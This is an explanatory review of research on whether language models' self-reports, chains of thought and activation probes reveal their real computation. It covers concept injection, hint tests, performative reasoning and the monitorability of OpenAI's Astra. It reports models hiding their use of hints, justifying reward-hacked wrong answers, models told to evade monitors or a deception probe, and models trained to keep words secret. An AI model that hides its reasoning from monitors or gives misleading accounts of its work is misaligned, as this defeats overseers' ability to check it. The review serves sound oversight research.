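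## What models say when asked about their own behaviour

When a model explains how it reached an answer, it generates the explanation in a later computation. The explanation may draw on traces of the earlier computation or only on what such explanations usually look like, and it can sound equally plausible either way.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the internal features that led Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer 95 when asked for 36 + 59. The model worked along two paths at once. One path estimated the size of the result, with features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and arrived at a sum near 92. The other path handled only the last digits, using a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the two paths gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how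 it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

The addition-table feature affects the model's output. It was also active when the model completed a journal citation, which required working out the year of volume 36 from the journal's founding date. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998.

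The model's account is partly right, since it did combine the 6 and the 9, but the researchers found a rough estimate where the model described a carry. They attribute the mismatch to the fact that a model learns to explain addition by imitating people's explanations but learns to add by whatever method works in training, and nothing in this process makes the explanation match the method.

Other self-reports may be better founded. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for calling a self-report introspective:

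- Accuracy: the description is true.
- Grounding: the description would change if the internal state changed. A model that calls itself a transformer is accurate, but it may only be repeating what it learned in training.
- Internality: the model does not infer the state from its own earlier output, as it might if it noticed that its previous replies were strange.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers a fact about its state before it puts that fact into words. If a researcher stimulates the concept of love and the model says "I am thinking about love", it may simply have had an impulse to say the word.

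The account of the addition already fails on accuracy. Lindsey acknowledges that his own experiments give only indirect evidence for the last condition.

### Habits that a model can name

Betley, Bao and colleagues reported in *Tell me about yourself* (2025) that models could accurately describe habits they had learned from fine-tuning. The training examples showed a habit but never described it. When asked, a model trained to make risky choices between lotteries described its own approach as "risk-seeking".

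Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of these experiments on open-weight models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025). In the first, Gemma 2 9B learned to take risks, for example by preferring an even chance of a large reward to a smaller certain one. In the second, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B learned to write insecure code. In the third, Gemma 2 27B learned to play Make Me Say, a game in which the model tries to get the other player to say a secret word without saying it first or revealing the aim. The table gives the share of answers in which each model showed awareness of its learned behaviour.

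| Habit | Example question | Adapters in all layers | Minimal adapter in one layer | Fixed steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | Which do you prefer: risk or safety? | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | Do you write secure or insecure code? | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Make Me Say, "ring" | Which of these ten words do you want the user to say? | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Make Me Say, "spring" | The same kind of question | 68% | 56% | 61% |

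An adapter is a small set of extra weights that fine-tuning adjusts while the original weights stay fixed. The minimal adapter can change a layer's output only along one direction, and the steering vector adds the same direction every time. Both produced nearly as much self-awareness as the larger adapters. The directions for risky choices and insecure code were nearly unrelated. A vector trained for one of these habits led to self-aware answers about the other in only 10 to 22 per cent of cases.

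These descriptions are accurate, and they depend on the same change that produces the habit. But the model could produce them without examining its own choices. A direction that represents something like risk could make the model more likely both to choose risky options and to use the word "risk". Lindsey reads an earlier steering result of this kind as evidence for a partly introspective mechanism, though a common cause would explain it just as well. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that the models may be adopting a separate "self-aware persona" for each context.

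Plunkett and colleagues, whose work Lindsey reviews, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights for the attributes of each option. The models could then report these weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices. This result is harder to explain as an association with a single word, which would not be enough to recover a set of random numbers.

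### Injecting a concept

To check whether a model's report depends on an internal state, a researcher has to know what that state is. Lindsey therefore created the state himself, using a form of steering he calls concept injection. He made a concept vector for a word such as "bread" by subtracting the model's average activation for other words from its activation for that word, a method Gurnee and colleagues later used too.

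In a new conversation, he told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. He added the vector to the activations at one layer, at a strength he could vary, from just before the question until the end of the reply.

A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injected thought before mentioning that concept. The order matters because a model that had already written "bread" for no reason could infer the injection from its own text.

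At the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials. None of the standard Claude models claimed to detect an injection across 100 trials without one. The true false-positive rate is therefore probably below 3 per cent, so lucky guesses can't account for the successes.

Failures were still far more common than successes. In one, the model denied detecting a thought about the ocean and then added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed", so the injected concept had evidently affected its reply. With stronger injections, the model often talked about the concept without recognising it as injected, or produced garbled text. The model also needed to know about the experiment. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection.

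The successful replies often added details, such as that the thought felt "overly intense". The experiment supports only the detection and naming of the concept. Naming it is less impressive than detecting it, because adding a "bread" vector makes a model more likely to say "bread" anyway. To report a detection, however, the model has to use information about whether its state fits the context.

In another experiment, Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and replaced its answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually said it was an accident. If he had also injected the "bread" vector while the model was reading the sentence, it more often said the word was intentional, and sometimes invented a reason. Injecting a different word, or injecting "bread" after the forced answer, did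 not have the same effect. The model apparently used its earlier activations to judge what it had intended. Its report matched its internal state but was wrong about what had happened, because the researcher had planted that state.

Models can also change their internal states on instruction, as the J-lens showed when Sonnet 4.5 did arithmetic while copying a sentence. Lindsey found a similar effect with concept vectors. While a model copied a sentence, its activations were more similar to the "aquariums" vector when he told it to think about aquariums than when he told it not to. Other researchers found the same difference in 14 open-weight models with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. Because the difference did not grow with model size, they suspect a simple mechanism that marks certain words for attention rather than self-knowledge. They also asked two Qwen3 models, which were deliberately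 answering some questions wrongly, to hide this from a deception probe. The models kept giving wrong answers, but none of the instructions lowered the probe's score.

### A bias towards yes

Lindsey tested whether injecting a vector simply pushes a model towards saying yes, even if it has detected nothing. He injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. The model also didn't seem to be saying yes just so it could talk about the concept. When he told it that it could talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, the detection rate was still 18 per cent.

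The result is less clear in other models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) reports Godet's finding that injection moved Mistral-22B's logits towards "yes" by a similar amount when the model was asked about injected thoughts and when it was asked whether 1 + 1 = 3. But Godet also found that the model detected injections better than chance in a task that did not ask for a yes or no answer.

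*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Detection rates among usable replies ranged from 4 to 54 per cent for Qwen and from 4 to 32 per cent for Llama, depending on the layer. Neither model gave a false positive, but Qwen had only 30 control trials, so its true false-positive rate could still be nearly 10 per cent.

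Some control questions closely resembled the original one, which asked Qwen about thoughts injected into itself. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself, which suggests a bias specific to this kind of prompt. At layer 30, where this problem was smaller, Qwen still said in 29 per cent of replies that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than the rate for the original question at that layer, so Qwen probably does detect some injections. But the bias accounts for part of the headline rate, and unrelated control questions would not have revealed it.

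Macar and colleagues offer a different argument against a simple bias. Suppose that a concept makes Gemma 3 27B say yes only because its vector has a component along one "yes" direction, w. Now inject the difference between two concept vectors, a − b, and then its opposite, b − a. The effects on the answer would be

w · (a − b) and w · (b − a) = −w · (a − b)

One of these is positive and the other negative, so if a single direction explained detection, at most one of the two injections could produce a yes. But both did for 23 per cent of 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model often detected. A single direction affects detection but can't fully explain it.

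The researchers traced the remaining effect to two groups of features. "Gate" features favour the answer "No" and are usually most active when there is no injection. An injected vector activates many "evidence carrier" features, which suppress the gates and so allow the model to answer "Yes". When the researchers returned the main gates to their normal values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they copied the gates' values from injected runs into normal ones, the model falsely reported an injection in up to 25 per cent of trials.

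*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reports a small circuit, identified through individual attention heads, that recurs in three model families. Macar and colleagues, however, found no single attention head that mattered much in Gemma and attribute most of the effect to multilayer perceptrons. The exact mechanism is therefore unsettled, though interventions in both studies suggest that a general tendency to agree does not fully explain the effect.

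### Denials that the internal state contradicts

Debug readings can show that a model responded to an injection even when it denies one. Lederman and Mahowald applied the logit lens to trials in which their models said there was no injection. In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but the later layers reduced it. On ordinary questions whose correct answer was no, injection lowered this ratio, so a general bias toward "yes" does not explain the rise.

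In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) found the same conflict in Qwen-32B with a stricter method. They injected a concept only while the model processed the first turn of the conversation and asked about it in the next, so the model had to use stored activations from the earlier turn to answer correctly. By default, it reported an injection in 0.3 per cent of trials, although its intermediate layers registered the change. Adding accurate information about how introspection might work in a language model raised the rate to 39.9 per cent.

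Post-training seems to both create this ability and suppress it. Macar and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect an injection in about 40 per cent of trials with one and 42 per cent of trials without, so its answers did not show whether there had been an injection. OLMo 3.1 32B could not distinguish the two kinds of trial after supervised fine-tuning. It began to do so only after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Fine-tuning on the better answers alone did not have this effect, so the contrast between better and worse answers seems to matter.

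Post-training also teaches assistants to refuse some requests, and Macar and colleagues suggest that it teaches them to deny having thoughts. They removed the direction associated with refusal from Gemma's activations and used a weaker injection than before. Detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and false positives rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. The model both detected the injection and named the concept in 24.1 per cent of trials, up from 4.6 per cent. A denial may therefore be a learned response, so it is weak evidence that nothing registered internally.

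### Noticing a change without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald also examined cases where the models detected an injection but named the wrong concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong answers, 75 per cent were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21 per cent. The other wrong answers also tended to be concrete, pleasant and common words, with no apparent relation to the injected concept.

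In another test, the researchers placed the concept's name in the conversation before asking about injected thoughts. This helped the models identify the concept more than it helped them detect the injection. The researchers conclude that the models can notice something unusual without knowing what it is, and then supply a likely word. They think the right word mostly comes from the ordinary effect of steering. They compare this with an account by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, in which people sense that something has happened in their minds and then make up an explanation.

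Critics argue that noticing an anomaly is not introspection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* discusses criticism from Singh and colleagues, who say that the results fit general anomaly detection and ask for evidence of a separate process that monitors the first. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) adds that models cannot reliably tell a change to their internal state from a manipulation of their input. If a model reacts the same way to both, its answer is not evidence that it can introspect.

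*A mechanistic study* replies that detecting an anomaly counts as introspection if the anomaly is internal, the report depends on it, and the report is more than a direct translation of the change into words. This dispute is partly about definitions, but the difference between detecting an anomaly and describing it matters a lot to someone relying on the report, because "something unusual is affecting me" may be informative even when the description that follows is a guess.

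### Training models to explain themselves

Training can improve models' reports about their internal states. Macar and colleagues improved Gemma's reports by training a single vector and adding it to the model's activations. On 100 concepts outside the training set, detection rose by 75 percentage points and detection with correct naming rose by 55 points, with no false positives. Rivera and Africa, whose results they cite, fine-tuned models to detect steering with up to 95.5 per cent accuracy and to identify 71.2 per cent of new concepts, but this training weakened the models' refusals.

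Explaining an ordinary computation is a more useful skill than detecting an artificial one. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the results of interpretability experiments. The model learned to describe what its internal features represent and to predict how activation patching or removing parts of the input would affect its answer. Because the experiments supply the correct answers, the training can reward explanations for matching the computation rather than for sounding reasonable.

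Li's essay *Introspective Interpretability* describes difficulties with training a model to explain itself. The training can change the model's behaviour, which makes the original labels out of date. Some questions are also too easy. Given "Paris is the capital of", anyone can guess that "Paris" and "capital" affect the answer more than "the", so a correct explanation does not require any access to the model's computation.

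### Better than an outside observer

A model may describe its own behaviour correctly by guessing from evidence that anyone could have used. To rule this out, a researcher needs to compare the model with an outside observer. Binder, Chua and colleagues introduced a version of this test in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained other models on the same data about the first model's behaviour.

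Let A(i, j) be the accuracy with which model i predicts the behaviour of model j in new cases, after training on a record of how j behaves. The first model has privileged access to facts about itself if

A(1, 1) > A(2, 1)

The model trained to predict itself and the model it is compared with must have the same evidence, and Li adds that they need equal resources for training and for answering. If the model predicting itself still does better, it must be using information that the record does not contain. Binder and colleagues found such an advantage, and the models also adapted their predictions when the researchers changed the models' behaviour.

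A model's advantage in predicting its own behaviour can come from similarity alone. Song and colleagues, whose work Lindsey reviews, argue that models predict other models better the more similar they are, and every model is most similar to itself. They found no further benefit from being the same model. A strict test would therefore need a near-copy of the model as the observer. Lindsey accepts that a model has privileged access to its own learned abstractions, but he calls predictions of this kind self-modelling because they need not involve awareness of a current state.

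Several newer tests found that models had no advantage in judging themselves. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B learned to judge claims about how they would behave if the prompt were different. Training clearly improved their judgements, even on a new source of prompts, but each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so the self-reports were useful but not introspective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cites a finding by Song and colleagues that models could predict their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random their outputs are, no better than that of other models.

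Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how often models showed particular behaviours in nine evaluations under different conditions, and asked the models to predict those rates. A model's predictions about itself were no more accurate than its predictions about "capable AI agents in general", and other models' predictions about themselves matched its behaviour at least as well as its own did. Larger models showed no special knowledge of themselves either. The only consistent effect of asking about "you" was that models predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for a generic agent.

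Models have done better at explaining particular answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped observers predict its behaviour more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. Access to the model's written reasoning could explain some of this advantage, but Gemma 3 models also showed it, and they do not write out separate reasoning. Li and colleagues likewise found that each model explained its own computations better than other models did, including more capable ones, for all three types of explanation. Explanations of features were also more accurate when the explaining model resembled the target model, so Song's objection may apply here too.

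Concept injection passes the test if the observer can read only the conversation. The text before the model's reply is the same with and without the injection, so this observer could not tell the trials apart. An observer with access to the activations might do much better than the model. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* criticises the field for rarely using an independent observer who reads the model's visible output.

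| Kind of self-report | Result against an outside observer |
|---|---|
| Noticing an injected concept | Passed against a reader of the conversation, but often missed by the model |
| Explaining its own features and the effects of interventions, after training | Passed against other trained models |
| Explaining a particular answer | Passed against other models' explanations |
| Predicting its own answers, after training | Mixed: an advantage in *Looking Inward*, none in *Would this change your answer?* |
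| Predicting how often it behaves in a certain way | Failed |
| Predicting its sampling temperature | Failed |

The table omits naming a trained habit because the experiments on risky choices and insecure code did not include this comparison. An observer who read the training examples could probably also name the habit. The model's answer could still help an auditor who has no access to those examples, but its accuracy would not show that the model had learned about the habit by introspection.

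## Whether written reasoning matches the computation

A chain of thought can affect the answer, unlike an explanation the model gives afterward, because the model computes every later token partly from it. It may still be an incomplete debug reading, since the model can also use information directly from the question without writing it down. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares written reasoning to a person thinking out loud, which often, but not always, gives some insight into how the person reasons.

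Researchers call reasoning faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect a behaviour of interest by reading the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work in which models appeared faithful but were still hard to monitor because their reasoning left out key factors.

### Changing the written steps

Altering the written reasoning can show whether it affects the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) did this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes. Replacing the reasoning with a row of full stops eliminated the gain in accuracy, so extra computing time alone could not explain the gain. Reasoning was less faithful on easier addition problems.

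Jia and Mu (2026) applied a similar test to three small open models in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took a model's correct answers that had at least three reasoning steps, changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. With Gemma 2 9B, 3.9 per cent of the altered runs on school mathematics problems ended in a wrong answer. The figure was 22.3 per cent on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, and 40.9 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

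The mathematics problems had altered numbers or operations, whereas the other two sets had errors in words, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was right. To separate the effect of the kind of error from that of the task's difficulty, Jia and Mu also tried each kind of error on the other kind of task. Errors in words led to wrong answers in only 6.5 per cent of runs on school mathematics, while numerical errors did so in 64.5 per cent of runs on the multistep arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard. They conclude that difficulty matters far more than the kind of error. But errors in words led to wrong answers in less than 25 per cent of runs on the same arithmetic, so the kind of error can matter a great deal too.

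If a model recovers from an error planted in a step of its written reasoning, its answer did not depend on that step as written. The original step may still have been useful, since the model could have rederived it from the question. If the model follows the error, the text influences the answer, but Jia and Mu point out that this does not show that the text reflects the internal computation.

For some tasks, a transformer needs the content of its reasoning. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves limits on how accurate any transformer can be when filler or a restatement of the question replaces that content. If every step depends on the one before, as in tracking the result of a long series of shuffles, accuracy falls to chance. The researchers trained small transformers on such problems and found, as predicted, that accuracy was perfect with the reasoning and at chance when they erased it. The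 proof does not require the text to be faithful or even readable by people.

### The hint test

In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 would mention information that had changed their answers. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were neutral, such as invented metadata that listed the answer or a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. Others were more worrying, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system and that the correct answer was A.

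In one example, Claude answered D to the plain question and C when the metadata gave C as the answer. Since the question was otherwise the same, the switch is evidence that the model used the hint. The researchers corrected for switches that happen by chance, then checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint.

Claude mentioned the hints in 25 per cent of the cases where it had used them, and R1 did so in 39 per cent. For the group of hints that included the unauthorised access, Claude's rate was 41 per cent and R1's was 19 per cent. The reasoning that left out the hint was on average much longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

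In another experiment, the researchers rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. It learned to do so in over 99 per cent of cases, but in most settings it mentioned the trick less than 2 per cent of the time. Instead, it often wrote a justification for the wrong answer. Training on hard mathematics and coding problems, where reasoning is more useful, made Claude mention hints more often at first, but the rates levelled off at 28 per cent on one benchmark and 20 per cent on another.

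*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that leaving out a hint may make an explanation incomplete without making it false, since a short text can't describe everything in a highly parallel computation. This is reasonable if the hint only tipped a close decision. It is less convincing when the model argues at length for an option it rejected without the hint, because the explanation then misleads the reader about why the model chose that option. Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to contradictory questions and support it with different reasoning each time.

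The R1 figure is less certain than the Claude one. In repeat runs, R1 followed incorrect hints far less often, and the share of hints it appeared to mention depended heavily on which language model graded the reasoning.

Newer models still follow hints, although recent Claude models follow wrong ones less often than 3.7 Sonnet. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot and Hao (2026) tested 11 models from six families on questions that each model could usually answer. They compared how often a model silently followed a simple hint to a wrong option with how often it chose that option without the hint. The first rate was higher for every model, by between 3 percentage points (gpt-oss-120b) and 38 (GPT-5.5).

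### Reasoning after the answer is settled

The hint test can show that something is missing from the text, but not when the model settled on its answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, followed this through the reasoning of two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. Most of the researchers work at Goodfire, an interpretability company. They tried to predict the model's final choice among four options in three ways, at successive points in the text:

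- A probe read the activations up to that point. It was an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each position.
- Forced answering cut the reasoning off and made the model choose immediately.
- A monitor, here the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the answer it indicated, or none.

On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that consists mainly of recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start. The monitor was much less accurate at first and caught up later. On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave one option a probability of more than 90 per cent before R1 had written anything. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. The researchers call such reasoning performative.

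On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the accuracy of all three methods started low and improved gradually. The table shows the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose over the course of the reasoning. A value near 0 means they rose at about the same rate.

| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
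| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

GPT-OSS therefore showed a smaller contrast between easy and hard questions than R1 did. The measure also compares only rates of increase, so a probe that stayed ahead of the monitor by a constant amount would score 0. The probe was still somewhat ahead on GPQA-Diamond.

An early correct prediction on an easy question isn't very surprising. A capable outsider could often guess R1's answer from the question alone, whereas the monitor had instructions to report only what the text indicated. In these cases, the text doesn't show that the model could already answer with confidence.

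Much of the later text also did little to improve accuracy. The researchers stopped R1 once the probe was 95 per cent confident and used the probe's prediction as the answer. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, a web summary of the work, reports that this saved 68 per cent of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97 per cent of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, it saved 33 per cent with no loss of accuracy.

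Expressions of doubt seem to be partly genuine. Boppana and colleagues counted the steps in which R1 reconsidered, backtracked or announced a realisation. These steps made up 2.0 per cent of the reasoning in responses where the probe was at least 90 per cent confident throughout, and 4.5 per cent in the others. In their abstract, they write that such steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction, a stronger claim than these figures support. On MMLU-Redux, R1's reconsiderations tended to follow a shift in the probe's prediction, while in GPT-OSS the written change of direction tended to come first.

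Goodfire does not consider performative reasoning deceptive. Reinforcement learning mainly rewards correct final answers, so it does little to train a model to stop writing early or to state how confident it already is.

### Forecasts and the evidence behind them

A model may have memorised the answers to multiple-choice questions. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied predictions of news events instead. The paper comes from Goodfire and Eternis, a company that builds forecasting models, and shares some authors with *Reasoning Theater*. The main model it studied, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, reads several news articles, writes out its reasoning, and gives an answer with a probability that the answer is correct.

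The stated probabilities were too high. When the model gave its answer a probability of about 0.93, it was right 70 per cent of the time, and at 0.75 it was right only 44 per cent of the time. To measure the overall mismatch, the researchers sorted the forecasts into groups b by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |share correct in b − average confidence in b|

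Here n(b) is the number of forecasts in a group and N is the total. A perfect forecaster would score 0. The stated probabilities scored 0.093, and a probe trained to predict whether the answer was correct scored 0.044.

The probe and the stated probabilities were about equally good at telling right forecasts from wrong ones, with an AUC of about 0.76 for both, but the probe's probabilities were better calibrated. A correction fitted to the stated probabilities might achieve much of the same improvement. In a separate mathematics test, with a model trained to state calibrated confidence, the corrected stated confidence had an error of 0.125, compared with 0.143 for the probe. On two other models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, the probe ranked forecasts better than the stated probabilities, though on GLM-4.7-Flash its advantage was uncertain without the cases where the reasoning revealed the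 answer.

Sarfati and colleagues then removed one article at a time and checked whether the forecast and the reasoning changed. In 460 cases the stated probability moved by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of these, or 23 per cent, the reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs on the same prompt. They compared the reasoning by overlap of words and characters, which may miss a small but important change in the argument. They also averaged only three runs per prompt, so chance may explain some of the smaller shifts in probability.

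When a fabricated article was added instead, the written reasoning showed its influence much more often. The model adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81.2 per cent of 489 questions, and adopted it without mentioning it on 2.5 per cent. Models may be more likely to discuss an article they are given than to write differently because one is missing.

Across both experiments, the probe's reading moved in the same direction as the forecast in 84 per cent of cases. For the 107 removals that left no trace in the reasoning, the figure was 79 per cent. The probe was trained to predict correctness and detects only that something relevant to the forecast has changed. It can't identify the article responsible or show any intent to hide it, although Sarfati and colleagues call it a "lie detector".

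A larger version of the model had mostly settled its forecasts before it wrote out any reasoning. When it had to answer immediately, it gave its usual answer on 67 per cent of the test questions and stated nearly the same confidence. Writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. An auditor who read that reasoning to learn why the model made a forecast would often be reading text written after the model had mostly settled on its answer.

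### Tasks that need the written steps

Most of these failures involve answers that a model can reach without writing much. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (METR, 2025) proposes treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad that should be most informative when the model needs it. METR, which evaluates AI systems, repeated Anthropic's test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B with clues of varying difficulty.

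The researchers used math problems that the models could not solve on their own and whose answers were whole numbers, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. One clue gave the answer as the length of a Latin sentence plus 4,002. To judge how much written reasoning a clue required, they measured how likely the model was to give the clue's answer when it had to reply immediately. By this measure, the three clues they took from Anthropic's test were trivial for every model.

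METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without reasoning in writing. The reasoning plausibly omitted both the steps and any mention of the clue in only three runs, and those may have been labelling errors. Even in this setting, the models did not reliably meet the stricter standard of explicitly mentioning the clue. They often worked through the clue's calculation without saying where it came from, but a reader could still tell what they were doing.

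This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions, but a hint can be easy to read even when the question is hard. A model that can't easily answer the question may rely more on a simple hint, and it can do so without writing about the hint.

METR also had another model, o3, judge from the reasoning whether a run had used a clue, without seeing the clue. It correctly identified 99.3 per cent of the runs that had used a clue and 96.2 per cent of those that had not. If only one run in 1,000 used a clue, o3 would still wrongly flag about 38 runs for each one it correctly flagged. METR notes that it used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may have led them to mention the clues more often.

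Dhoot and Hao found a similar pattern in newer models. Their complex hints had to be decoded, for example by numbering the letters from A = 0 and taking the remainder of X + D after division by 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26 and the remainder is 2, which points to C. No model silently followed such hints more than 5 percentage points above its baseline. When models did follow one, they worked it out in the text. The low rate of silent use does not prove that the models were being open, since they may have been unable to decode the hints or unwilling to use them.

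The researchers also measured how much each model needs written reasoning to decode a hint:

necessity = accuracy with reasoning − accuracy when answering immediately

Whether a model needs to write out its reasoning depends on the model as well as the task. Claude Opus 4.8 could use hints that involved multiplying large numbers without writing anything, while most of the other models could not. A task that forces one model to show its work may therefore not force a more capable one to do so. Whether a model needed to write out its steps had little relation to whether it concealed its use of a hint. Models often wrote out steps they could have skipped, and no model left more than 30 per cent of the hints it followed unmentioned on any task. Dhoot and Hao warn that this openness could disappear if developers optimised models against monitors.

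### Summaries and current models

Many products do not show the raw reasoning. Recent GPT and Gemini models, and newer Claude models such as Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, show only a summary, which can omit information that the model wrote down. If a summary mentions a hint, the raw text probably did too, but if it does not, an outsider can't tell whether the hint was missing from the raw text or only from the summary. The 38-point figure for GPT-5.5 may partly reflect this, and it is not directly comparable with the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose raw reasoning the researchers could read.

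Developers can read their own models' raw text, regardless of who else can, and OpenAI includes it in its internal monitoring. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) states that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, which calls the decrease "substantial".

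The same overview describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to violate safety and security restrictions. This is compatible with OpenAI's concerns about monitorability, because alignment is about how often the model misbehaves, while monitorability is about how much a reader could learn from its reasoning if it did. OpenAI based those concerns largely on tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and these tests do not measure how often the model would do so in ordinary use. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

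Future designs could make written reasoning less necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by OpenAI's use of looped transformers in Astra. A looped transformer passes its activations through the same layers more than once, so it can do more computation before writing a token. The experts were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies taking the technique further, until models reasoned in steps that people could not read at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

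## How probes and text decoders can misreport a model

Auditors who can't rely on a model's written reasoning can look at its activations instead, but the tools for reading activations can also give wrong results. A probe is trained on labelled examples and may respond to a quirk of those examples. A text decoder is itself a language model, so part of what it writes may come from what it learned in training rather than from the activations.

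### What a probe learns from its examples

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 short patient cases to Qwen 2.5 7B and asked it to identify the urgent ones. Physicians had judged 144 of the cases hazardous, for example because of a drug interaction or a risk of suicide. The model flagged 65 of these (45 per cent) in its replies. A linear probe on layer 23 separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982.

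The paper's gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and behaviour mixes two different measures. It subtracts a detection rate, which depends on a threshold, from an AUC, which combines results across all thresholds. The replies also flagged 16 per cent of the harmless cases. If the evidence behind the replies follows two bell curves of equal width, the detection rate and this false-alarm rate correspond to an AUC of about 0.74, which makes the gap about 24 points.

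The probe's score may also overstate what the model knows. Physicians invented 200 of the cases, including 132 of the hazards. The other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, and only 12 of those were hazardous. Suppose that a probe recognised only whether a physician had written the case. It would give the higher score to 132 of the 144 hazards and the lower score to 188 of the 256 harmless cases, for an AUC of

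(132/144 + 188/256) / 2 ≈ 0.83

with no medical knowledge at all. The real probe did better than this, but it already reached 0.954 at layer 3, before the network had done much more than register the words. On the logic task of Villuri and colleagues, by contrast, probes on such early layers did little better than guessing. Much of what the medical probe found was therefore probably wording or style.

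Researchers can check a probe by shuffling the labels and retraining it. Each activation in the medical test contains 3,584 numbers, so with only 400 cases a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling perfectly, and success on the training cases is not evidence that the probe works. On new cases, a probe trained on shuffled labels should score about 0.5. A higher score points to a flaw in the test, such as choosing the probe's settings using the test cases. Shuffling would not expose the problem with the two sources, because it also breaks the link between source and label.

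*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes 20 copies of Qwen3-8B, each trained to keep one of five words secret, with four copies per word. A probe identified the word almost perfectly, even when the copies were answering unrelated questions. But the probe's training and test data included examples from the same copies, so it may have recognised the copy instead of the word, as the paper acknowledges. Testing the probe on a copy it had never seen would settle this. Shuffling the word labels among whole copies before training the probe would also help, because a probe that recognised copies would still succeed.

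| Control | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | A flaw in how the researchers separated training and test data | An irrelevant feature that really does go along with the label |
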